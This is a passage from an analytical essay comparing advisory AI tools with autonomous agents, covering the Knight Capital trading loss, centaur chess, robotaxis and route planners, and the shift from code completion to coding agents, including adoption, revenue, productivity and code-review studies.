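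Gwern finds the episode unsurprising, because no high-frequency trading firm can keep many humans in the loop and stay profitable, and people then struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. This explains why nobody was approving the orders, but the SEC's findings suggest that Knight could have avoided most of the damage without slowing its trading. A second technician could have spotted the missing software, and an automatic limit could have stopped the orders once the firm's exposure grew too large. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have such limits, but it did not require a person to approve each order. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule.

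The case complicates the fourth premise, that removing the check gains more than the extra errors cost. A firm could have saved money for years by running a system like SMARS and then lost far more in one morning. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Other traders bore some of the cost in 2012. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so some people traded at worse prices than they otherwise would have. But the remedy was better automatic limits, which leave the economic case for agents in trading largely intact.

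### Teams of people and chess computers

A chess engine estimates how good each possible move is, and a player can treat the estimate as advice. In freestyle chess, people may consult any computers during a game, and a team of humans and computers is called a centaur. Other entrants let an engine play by itself, so freestyle tournaments provide a rare direct comparison of tools and agents at the same task.

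Between 2005 and 2008 there were eight large freestyle chess tournaments, in which players could use computers. In one of them, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, three grandmasters working with computers and human colleagues eliminated every opponent that relied mainly on computers except ZackS, which won the tournament. Nickel (2014) recalls in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that results in those years generally favoured teams of humans and computers ("centaurs"), although engines playing alone drew relatively many games, particularly when playing White.

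The evidence on move quality is more mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by entrants in these tournaments and about as many by computers elsewhere in the same years. The freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places in the ranking by how often their moves matched Stockfish's. But they took slightly fewer than half of the top places in the ranking by average error size, mainly because one series of computer-only matches scored very well. Those matches allowed more time per game than the freestyle tournaments, so the comparison is not quite even.

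It is less clear when human help stopped being useful. Gwern puts the turning point around 2007, when victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Yet in the 2014 tournament, which Nickel directed, centaurs were still ahead of pure engines after 18 of the 29 rounds, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses.

Centaurs took 56% of the points, but part of their lead came from having White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They won 24 games, 20 of them with White. If they had played each colour equally often and scored at the same rate with each colour, they would have taken about 54% of the points, and with so few decisive games, some of that remaining lead could be luck. They had no lead over a private engine running on powerful hardware, which won four games against them, lost four and drew 22.

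Nickel thinks the centaurs' advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. This partly reconciles his figures with Gwern's account, in which the human's role had shrunk largely to preparing openings. Working as a team also took time, whereas an engine playing alone can keep calculating throughout its opponent's thinking time and never has to wait for somebody to enter a move. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that many players wanted longer time limits, mainly because these might give humans a better chance to contribute.

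A 2014 game shows how a human check on chess engines can fail. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen move, but several engines rated it as no better than a draw. Günes trusted them, exchanged pieces and ended up in an equal position. His opponent had already noticed how strong the queen move was while watching the engine Komodo examine it. In a later test, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to first suggest the move, while Stockfish found it in three. A centaur, a human playing with engines, was supposed to have an advantage from knowing when to doubt one engine and consult another, but Günes had only a few minutes to do that.

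By 2024, software had taken over the main job of humans in centaur chess teams, which was to decide which engine to follow when engines disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that for years engines had been too strong for it to make sense for a human to decide this. The choice matters again because new engines work on different principles.

Chess therefore supports the third premise, that human checks add less as AI improves, but the decline was slow. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and centaurs were still ahead of engines in a strong tournament 17 years later. A person may improve a system's decisions long after the system alone has become better than any person. This is encouraging for sellers of advice, but chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and the human contribution could disappear faster or more slowly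 in other work.

The first premise fits chess poorly. Most players want to play the game themselves, so a program that won every game for them would be of little use. ChessBase advertises its Fritz 20 engine as a trainer and an opponent, and customers still play their own games in both cases.

### Route advice and robotaxis

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, and in 2011 he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect it to a car. Companies now make a business of connecting route planners to cars. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, grew out of a project Google had started in 2009.

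Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulator's data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 357,000 rides a week, or roughly one for every 110 residents of the state, and about 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September, bringing its total to 13 American metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

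It took so long partly because driving errors can kill people. If a human driver costs $15 per ride and a fatal crash costs $10 million, removing the driver saves money only when the software causes fewer than one extra fatal crash in about 670,000 rides, which is around two weeks of Waymo's rides in California. A company can't demonstrate that level of safety with a few thousand test drives. Regulators can also refuse permission even if the company calculates that removing the driver would save money. In mid-August 2026, California's regulator approved an expansion covering 18 counties, up from the five in Waymo's previous report.

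Physical operations also slow a robotaxi company down. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and brought them back gradually from the end of July. In the third quarter, 47.9% of the miles its cars drove in California were without a rider. Staff also helped the cars remotely 161,824 times, about four times per 100 rides, so Waymo still has to pay people to support its driverless cars. Hubbard points out that the need for help rises with the miles driven, so empty cars add to this cost. A company that offers route advice has none of these expenses because its users drive their own cars.

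Robotaxis support the first premise, because many people will pay to reach a destination without driving. But those people could already take a taxi, and robotaxis compete more directly with taxi drivers than with maps. Car owners outside Waymo's service area still need directions, and get them for free. The fifth premise, that competition hurts sellers who abstain, is weak here because robotaxis and directions mostly serve different needs. That could change if robotaxis became cheap and widespread enough for people to give up their cars.

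Gwern questions whether Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably tests changes on its users and keeps the changes that increase usage, and many drivers follow the directions without thinking. Their journeys alter the traffic, which feeds back into the data. On this view, the whole service resembles an agent that acts through drivers. The comparison is fair for traffic as a whole, and it also fits YouTube, which learns from how viewers respond to its suggestions. For an individual driver, though, advice still differs from action. A driver who sees that the recommended road is flooded can turn round, whereas a passenger in a robotaxi depends on the car, or on Waymo's remote staff, to detect the water.

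## Code completion gives way to coding agents

Programmers were among the first people to pay for language models, and within about five years the companies serving them went from selling suggestions to selling agents. Suggestion tools and agents are easier to compare in programming than in video recommendation or driving, because both have the same buyers, help with the same work and often come from the same company.

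### From the next line to the whole task

A completion tool works inside a programmer's editor. Suppose a programmer at a railway is writing a function that calculates fares from the distance and the passenger's age, and has typed the first line, which names the function and its inputs. The tool sends the surrounding code to a language model, which predicts what comes next. A few grey lines appear, perhaps ones that halve the fare for anyone under 16. The programmer presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing to dismiss them. Some tools also predict the next edit, such as a matching change further down the file. No suggestion enters the program until the programmer accepts it with a keystroke, so completion is strictly a prediction-only product.

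Programmers reject most of the suggestions that code completion tools make. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Murali and colleagues, which reported that programmers at Meta accepted 22% of the suggestions from the company's own tool, and that the tool generated 8% of Meta's code. It also reviews a study by Mozannar and colleagues, which found that programmers spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions from GitHub Copilot and only 14% writing new code. Because a completion tool suggests only a few lines at a time, programmers have to decide every few lines whether to accept its code, however good the model becomes.

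A coding agent starts from a task, such as a complaint that children are paying full fare on return tickets. It uses the agent loop described earlier, with a programmer's tools:

1. The agent searches the repository, which holds the project's files and their history, and opens the files that calculate fares.
2. It edits the code that looks wrong.
3. It runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check, for example, that a 12-year-old's return costs half the adult price.
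4. If a test fails, the error message goes into the model's prompt, and the next output is usually another edit.
5. When the tests pass, the agent may save its work as a commit, a recorded set of changes, and submit a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the main version.

Programmers can require approval for every edit and command, or let the agent run them all without asking. Even then, a colleague often reads the pull request before merging it. Human review has moved from every few lines to the end of the task, and the new code doesn't reach users until someone merges it.

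This arrangement suits agents unusually well. A bad edit in a working copy harms nobody, the programmer can undo it, and the tests catch some mistakes automatically. The loss from an unapproved step is usually far below the break-even loss, so approving each step isn't worth the programmer's time. That changes if the agent can also delete a live database or publish software without review.

### The products, 2021 to 2026

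| Date | Release | What the programmer receives |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot, preview | Suggested lines to accept or reject |
| June 2022 | GitHub Copilot, general release | The same, for a monthly fee |
| March 2024 | Devin, announced by the start-up Cognition | A whole task attempted by an agent |
| February 2025 | Copilot's agent mode and Anthropic's Claude Code, both as previews | Edits across many files, with commands and tests run along the way |
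| April and May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex, first on the programmer's computer, then in the cloud | The same, with the option of handing a task over entirely |
| February 2026 | Cursor's agents with their own cloud computers | Finished work with logs, recordings and previews |
| Later in 2026 | Cursor 3 | A screen for managing several agents, with the editor as a fallback |

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store and share code. Its first Copilot ran on an OpenAI model called Codex, a name OpenAI later reused for its coding agent.

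Devin's announcement did not quickly change how people worked. When Robbes and colleagues included 2024 in an early run of their analysis, they found extremely little use of coding agents. They think a coding agent's performance depends most on its language model, and they report that models have recently improved quickly at using tools and reasoning over long sequences of steps. The loop is simple enough that companies could have built one around the models of 2021, but those models would have made too many mistakes for most buyers. The economic argument helps predict the market's direction but is little help in predicting when a model will be good enough.

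Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) examines the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, which describes Claude Code as a tool that suggests the next line, as code completion does, and "goes further by planning, writing, testing, and debugging".

Cursor, a code editor from the company Anysphere, made the change most openly. In *The third era of AI software development*, its co-founder Truell (2026) divides the product's history into three periods. In the first, which lasted nearly two years, the main attraction was a code completion feature called Tab. In the second, programmers directed agents through conversation on their own computers, which kept them involved at every step and made it impractical to run more than a few agents at a time. In the third, each agent has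 a virtual machine in the cloud and can work for hours while the programmer does something else.

Truell's explanation of why the third period is arriving closely resembles the argument that approval becomes the bottleneck. One programmer can guide only a few conversations, so Cursor removed the need to guide them and gave programmers recordings and previews to review afterwards. He expects such agents to do the vast majority of development work by early 2027. InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* describes the interface that followed, which lists all of a user's local and cloud agents in one sidebar.

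### How many programmers have switched

Truell reports that Cursor had about 2.5 Tab users for every agent user in March 2025, but two agent users for every Tab user by February 2026. He also reports that agents running in the cloud created 35% of the pull requests that Cursor's engineers merged. Cursor sells agents, the essay containing these figures was published a day after the company launched a new agent, and nobody outside Cursor has checked them. Cursor's engineers also probably use its product more than most customers do.

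We can't tell from the ratios whether the number of people using Tab fell. The ratio of Tab users to agent users dropped fivefold, from 2.5 to 0.5, so if the number of agent users rose more than fivefold, the number of Tab users rose too. Truell reports that agent usage grew more than fifteenfold in a year, but usage can also grow when the same people run more agents.

For an independent measure, Robbes and colleagues looked for traces of agents in public GitHub projects. Many agents leave a configuration file in the repository, sign commits as a co-author or give their pull requests a recognisable label. They compiled nearly 200 such signs for 63 agents, checked samples of the matches by hand and found that roughly 1% or less were outright false.

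The study covered GitHub projects with at least 10 stars (a user's mark of approval), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months. These criteria exclude most of GitHub, which contains huge numbers of abandoned exercises and copies. Of the 128,018 projects in the final sample, 15,467 had agent files or instructions to keep such files out of the public repository. Another 12,951 had neither but did have commits that agents had made or helped to make. Together, the two groups give an adoption rate of 22.2% on 21 February 2026.

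The higher estimate, 28.7%, allows for projects that used agents but left neither agent files nor detectable agent commits. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had detectable agent commits. If the commit search missed the same share of projects without agent files, the 12,951 it found there would be 61% of about 21,220 that used agents. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, since nobody can observe how many projects use agents without leaving a trace.

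A project counts as having adopted an agent if it has just one qualifying file or signed commit, so adoption can mean very little use. Agents were widespread by early 2026, but among projects with detected agent commits, the median share of commits involving an agent after adoption was only 6.7%. The true share is probably higher, because users can turn off the signatures or commit the agent's work themselves.

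The timing of adoption suggests that the new products were one cause of it. Growth sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when Codex and several rivals appeared. It slowed in the autumn and rose sharply at the start of 2026, after developers had released models with more training in tool use. Copilot was the most widely adopted tool, used in 13,890 projects, so the company that had popularised code completion was also a leading supplier of agents.

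Newer projects use agents more. Files from agents appeared in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest tenth. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), a companion paper on recently created projects, found adoption more than twice as high as in the first paper's sample, drawn in August 2025. Programmers starting a new project have no old code for an agent to misunderstand and no established habits to give up.

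*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that in the projects it followed, agents' share of commits, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Claude Code accounted for half of the agent commits, although counting commits probably misses much of Codex's work, which tends to be identifiable from pull requests instead. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports nearly a million agent pull requests in popular repositories in 2025.

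None of these counts allows a direct comparison of agents with completion, because an accepted suggestion looks exactly like code the programmer typed and leaves no trace in a repository. Cursor's figures are less trustworthy than the GitHub study's, but they cover both products. The GitHub study shows that the growth of agents was not confined to one company's customers, but it leaves out private code, and a bank or a hospital may be more cautious about agents than a volunteer project.

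### What a seller earns from an agent

Model developers usually charge business customers by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. At an illustrative price of $20 per million output tokens, a 100-token completion brings the seller $0.002, while an agent run that writes a million tokens brings $20, as much as 10,000 such completions.

The seller also has to pay for computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, which left about 85 cents of each dollar. At that average, the seller would keep $17 from the $20 agent run and less than a fifth of a cent from the completion. A year earlier, Anthropic kept only 12 cents of each dollar, and the same run would have left $2.40. Selling large numbers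 of tokens has become far more profitable, whatever customers use them for.

These margins leave out the cost of developing the models. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, models released within the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the company has to keep paying for new ones to maintain its sales. Developing a model costs about the same however much customers use it, which adds to the pressure to sell more tokens.

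A day's work is a fairer comparison, because a million output tokens is a large job and programmers use completion many times a day. At the price above, 500 completions of 100 tokens each would bring the seller $1. For agents, Cursor publishes the average cost of a task in its own benchmark, including the tokens the model reads. In November 2026 this ranged from $0.31 with the cheapest model listed to $10.51 with the most expensive. Ten tasks a day with Claude Opus 5.5, at $2.85 each, would bring in $28.50, which is about 28 times as much as the completions but far less than 10,000 times as much.

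AI developers have also committed to computing capacity that code completion could hardly pay for. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. A programmer who paid $1 a day for completion would bring in $250 over a year of 250 working days. Anthropic would need more than 400 million such programmers to cover the bill, several times the number of programmers in the world.

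The incentive depends on how customers pay. Under a fixed monthly subscription, every extra token adds cost but no revenue, so a seller may prefer customers who use completion and rarely start an agent. Cursor, for example, offers other developers' models as well as its own, and has to pay those developers for the tokens its users consume. InfoQ notes that Cursor gives higher usage limits with its own model, Composer 2, which fits this concern. By Cursor's count, the most active 10% of its users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens, so under a flat price they would be by far its most expensive customers to serve.

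Even when customers pay by the token, a seller short of computing power may have little reason to encourage heavier use. According to Anthropic's filing, demand has consistently exceeded its available capacity. While that lasts, selling a token to an agent means not selling it to another customer. The large commitments make more sense if Anthropic expects demand from agents to keep growing after the new capacity arrives.

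Cost can also deter buyers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of token costs, and expects Anthropic to concentrate on making Claude Code cheaper to run. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If a programmer costs $80 an hour, a $10.51 task pays for itself once it saves eight minutes, and a $0.31 task once it saves about 14 seconds. Those savings are easy to achieve if the agent does the job properly, but a programmer can easily spend eight minutes discovering that it has failed.

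### Revenue from coding agents

The companies disclose little about what coding agents earn. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, but this includes both completion and agents. OpenAI includes Codex in its ChatGPT subscriptions, so it is hard to say what customers are paying for. Anthropic gave the clearest figure in February 2026, when it announced a funding round and put Claude Code's annualised revenue at over $2.5 billion, out of a company total of $14 billion. That was about 18% of Anthropic's revenue, a year after Claude Code's preview.

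Anthropic's total has grown quickly since then. The company said in April that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*). Reuters, relying on one unnamed person, reported that it had topped $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). The two latest figures come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026).

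| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Company statement |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | Company statement |
| April 2026 | Over $30 billion | Company statement |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Unnamed source |
| 30 September 2026 | About $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation |
| 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | Amended prospectus |

Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times one month of subscription fees, so one busy month can raise it a lot. Revenue under standard accounting rules was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year at that pace.

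Three reports on Anthropic's revenue leave it unclear how much of this growth came from agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most revenue comes from businesses paying by the token. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes explains that customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps, which uses more tokens per task. But businesses can also pay by the token to summarise documents or answer customers' questions, and none of the reports separates these uses from agents.

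The 18% from February is a minimum for agents' share at that time, because it covers only Anthropic's own coding product. It excludes tokens bought by customers who wrote their own agent loops or used Claude through Cursor. Even Anthropic could not easily calculate the full share, because it has limited information about what customers build. Rijo reports that people who use Claude's enterprise subscription for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average. Much of the largest customers' spending therefore probably comes from programmers and from software that calls the model automatically.

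Demand for coding agents may also be approaching a limit. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises this possibility because Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but rose by less than half in the third. October's rise of about 14%, if sustained for three months, would compound to 48%, almost the same as the third quarter's growth. Anthropic warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

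### What became of completion

Completion has survived as a feature. Truell writes that most Cursor users never touch the Tab key, but he also puts the ratio of agent users to Tab users at two to one. If every user uses at least one of the two features, then between a third and a half of all users still use Tab. The share is a third if nobody uses both, and a half if every Tab user also runs agents.

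Some programmers object to the shift to agents. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ complained that Cursor's agent screen "makes you lose any connection to your code", and a Hacker News commenter said that supervising models involved so many interruptions that it was practically impossible to concentrate. These comments don't show how many people feel this way, but they describe a real difference between the products. A programmer who knows exactly what to write may find it quicker to accept a suggested line than to explain the task to an agent and read its work. Agents also take away part of the work's appeal for people who enjoy writing code, as most chess players enjoy choosing their own moves.

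Cursor kept the old editor for these users, and anyone can switch back to it. Once a company has built completion, keeping it costs little and gives people who distrust agents a reason to stay. GitHub also kept Copilot's suggestions when it added agents. The two best-known sellers of completion thus kept customers who wanted agents by selling agents themselves. A new company that offered only completion would have to charge for something that Copilot and Cursor already include with an agent.

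## What coding agents deliver compared with completion tools

Companies now spend large sums on coding agents, but sales figures don't measure how much the buyers gain. The economic argument assumes that buyers gain more from agents than from suggestions. A good test would randomly give some programmers an agent and others only code completion, then compare the value of the software each group produced. Most studies use an easier design, either comparing AI tools with no AI or following programmers and projects before and after they adopt a tool.

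### Randomised trials

In the best-known early experiment on completion tools, programmers with GitHub Copilot completed tasks 55.8% faster (Peng and colleagues, 2023, cited in Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing AI Coding Agents*). Experiments like this use isolated tasks, which leave out much of the work on a large project, such as finding the right file or agreeing on a change with colleagues.

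In a larger set of trials in ordinary workplaces, Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a random subset of their programmers an assistant that suggested code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 4,867 programmers and found that the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

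By contrast, a trial by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use early-2025 AI tools such as Cursor (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they already knew, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The sample was small, and people who know their code well may have the least to gain from help.

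METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the newcomers (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruitment harder. People who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. The trial compared AI of any kind with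 no AI, so even a reliable result would not have shown how much agents add to completion tools.

### Adding agents to projects that already used AI

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) come closer to that comparison in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*. They studied public GitHub projects that received at least ten pull requests from agents. Most of the projects adopted agents in spring or summer 2025. Of these projects, 401 showed no trace of AI editing tools, and another 117 had used an AI editor, such as Cursor, before their first agent pull request. They matched both groups with similar projects that had not adopted agents and estimated how much each group changed relative to its matches.

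| Average change after adopting an agent | Projects with no trace of AI editors | Projects that already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity score | +35% | +43% |

The warnings come from a program that scans code for likely faults without running it. The complexity score measures how hard the code is for a person to follow. It rises, for example, when a programmer nests one condition inside another.

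The second group's commits rose for about three months, but six months after adoption they were around 35% below the level expected without agents. If agents were worth much more than the tools they replaced, this group should have sped up too. But the group is small, and its average change in commits could plausibly be anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. Its projects are also more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68 in the first group. Maintainers of popular projects may review changes more strictly, so the difference between the groups may have little to do with earlier AI use.

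The two groups also don't correspond well to projects that used completion and projects that used no AI. Agarwal and colleagues identified earlier AI use from the configuration files of editors that could already run agents. Robbes and colleagues point out that completion alone leaves no such trace. Some projects in the first group had probably used completion for years, in which case part of their 36% gain came from moving from completion to agents. Some in the second group may already have used agents in the editor, which would have left them less to gain from another one.

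The evidence on quality is worrying but inconclusive. In the first group, code complexity rose by about 21% in the month of adoption and by about 49% after five months. In the second group, it was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused all of the increase.

### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. It distinguishes between completion tools, interactive agents that work while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents that finish a task alone and submit a pull request.

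Demirer and colleagues studied completion users who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only completion, and agent users who started with Claude Code, Codex or Copilot's agents in 2025. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. The table gives the estimated changes in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output | Completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
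|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The paper's best-known result is that AI raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. A release is a numbered version of a program that its developers publish for others to use. The 180% is the sum of the increases from completion tools, interactive agents and autonomous agents. The 30% leaves out autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases themselves, so it doesn't measure what they contribute to finished software.

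Interactive agents raised commits about three times as much as completion did. That comparison may favor agents, because less active developers gained more from both tools, and agent users averaged about 6 commits a week before adoption while completion users averaged 18. But the most active quarter of each group started at similar levels, with 24 commits a week for completion users and 21 for agent users. In those quarters, completion raised commits by 21% and interactive agents by 62%, which is still about three times as much.

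The lead in releases is less certain. Given the standard errors, the ten-point gap between the two tools could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 20 points. The results also vary by product. Claude Code users published 29% more releases. Users of Codex and Copilot's interactive agent made many more commits, but their estimated increases in releases were 0.2% and 1.3%, neither distinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may have attracted more skilled programmers, who would benefit more from any tool. The release estimates also exclude everyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, which is most of the sample.

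Developers may adopt a new tool just as they become busier, which would make any tool look productive. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. If none of that increase was due to Docker, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents would remain after accounting for it, but less than half of the 36% increase for completion tools would.

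Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which people have to combine the output of each stage with their own effort at the next. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

*G* = (0.75 × *A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The constants were chosen to fit the results for completion tools. These tools multiplied the lines of code by 3.28, which gives a calculated factor of 1.54 for the number of files changed, close to the measured 1.51. Four more steps, from files to commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases, give a factor of 1.09 for releases, compared with a measured 1.10.

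The formula also limits how much completion can increase releases. If the tool produced unlimited code instantly, the term with *A* would vanish, and five steps would give about 9.5% more releases, barely above the 9.1% the formula gives for the Copilot of 2022. This limit resembles Amdahl's law, applied stage by stage. On these assumptions, buyers could gain much more only from tools that also help with later stages, as agents do. But the model is deliberately simple, and programmers can use the time they save on typing to test and release software, which would raise the limit.

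More releases may not mean more useful software either. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps still received roughly the same number of ratings in total during their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time for them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and they have no data on software that companies write for their own use, where a small program can be valuable to a handful of employees.

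### Reviewers fall behind

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and didn't limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

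He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. They compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same month, and estimate that AI raised output by 46% at April 2026 usage levels. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods miss gains that grow over time. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The researchers count the first use of either Cursor or Claude Code as adoption, so their estimates don't separate completion from agents. By the end of the study, however, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

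Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, and most of their extra reviews were approvals without comment.

This strongly supports the premise that approval becomes the bottleneck. The company responded by asking more of its reviewers and, in some cases, doing without them. Developers did not reverse earlier changes more often, and soon after merging AI-written work they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These measures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would miss code that works now and is hard to change later.

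Two other papers report similar strains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Pull requests with traces of AI were usually less likely than others to receive human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the software vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer.

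### What happens to agents' code

Agents still produce a lot of work that nobody uses. Pinna and colleagues examined 7,156 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and summer 2025. Maintainers merged 69% of them, including 82% of changes to documentation, 66% of new features and 55% of attempts to make a program faster. For every rejected pull request, the buyer still pays the agent's fee and a reviewer still spends time on it.

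Pinna and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues of 456,000 agent pull requests, which found that agents submitted work faster than people but a smaller share of it was accepted. An agent's speed can make up for a lower acceptance rate if reviewing takes little time, but when reviewers are already overloaded, the extra rejected pull requests take up time they need for other work.

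Merged code can also cause problems later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later changes replaced or removed agents' lines about as often as human ones, but for different reasons. Agents' lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents also introduced serious security warnings at about one and a half times the human rate per line.

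Xia and Miller could not see whether a programmer had accepted suggestions from a completion tool, so their "human" code includes some that AI helped to write. This blurs the comparison between agents and people but makes it more relevant to a buyer choosing between agents and completion tools. Agents' lines needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human lines for each additional 10% of a software project's pull requests that went unreviewed. The link is only just statistically significant, and projects that skip reviews may have other weaknesses that cause the extra maintenance. If reviews do prevent some of this work, a company that drops them to keep up with its agents may lose part of the saving to repairs. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines.

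### Why adoption can outrun measured gains

Users are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's first trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them slower. Companies also tend to publicise how much of their code AI produces. Google, for example, reports a figure of 75% for new code. Xia and Miller object that such figures measure the tool's output but are little guide to whether the code is reliable or maintainable.

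Some employers leave their staff little choice about using AI. According to He and colleagues, Shopify now expects all its staff to be good at using AI, and Coinbase fired engineers for not taking it up. Under such rules, adoption reflects what executives expect from AI more than what programmers have gained. Executives may also fear falling behind rivals who claim large gains, but these studies did not measure that motive.

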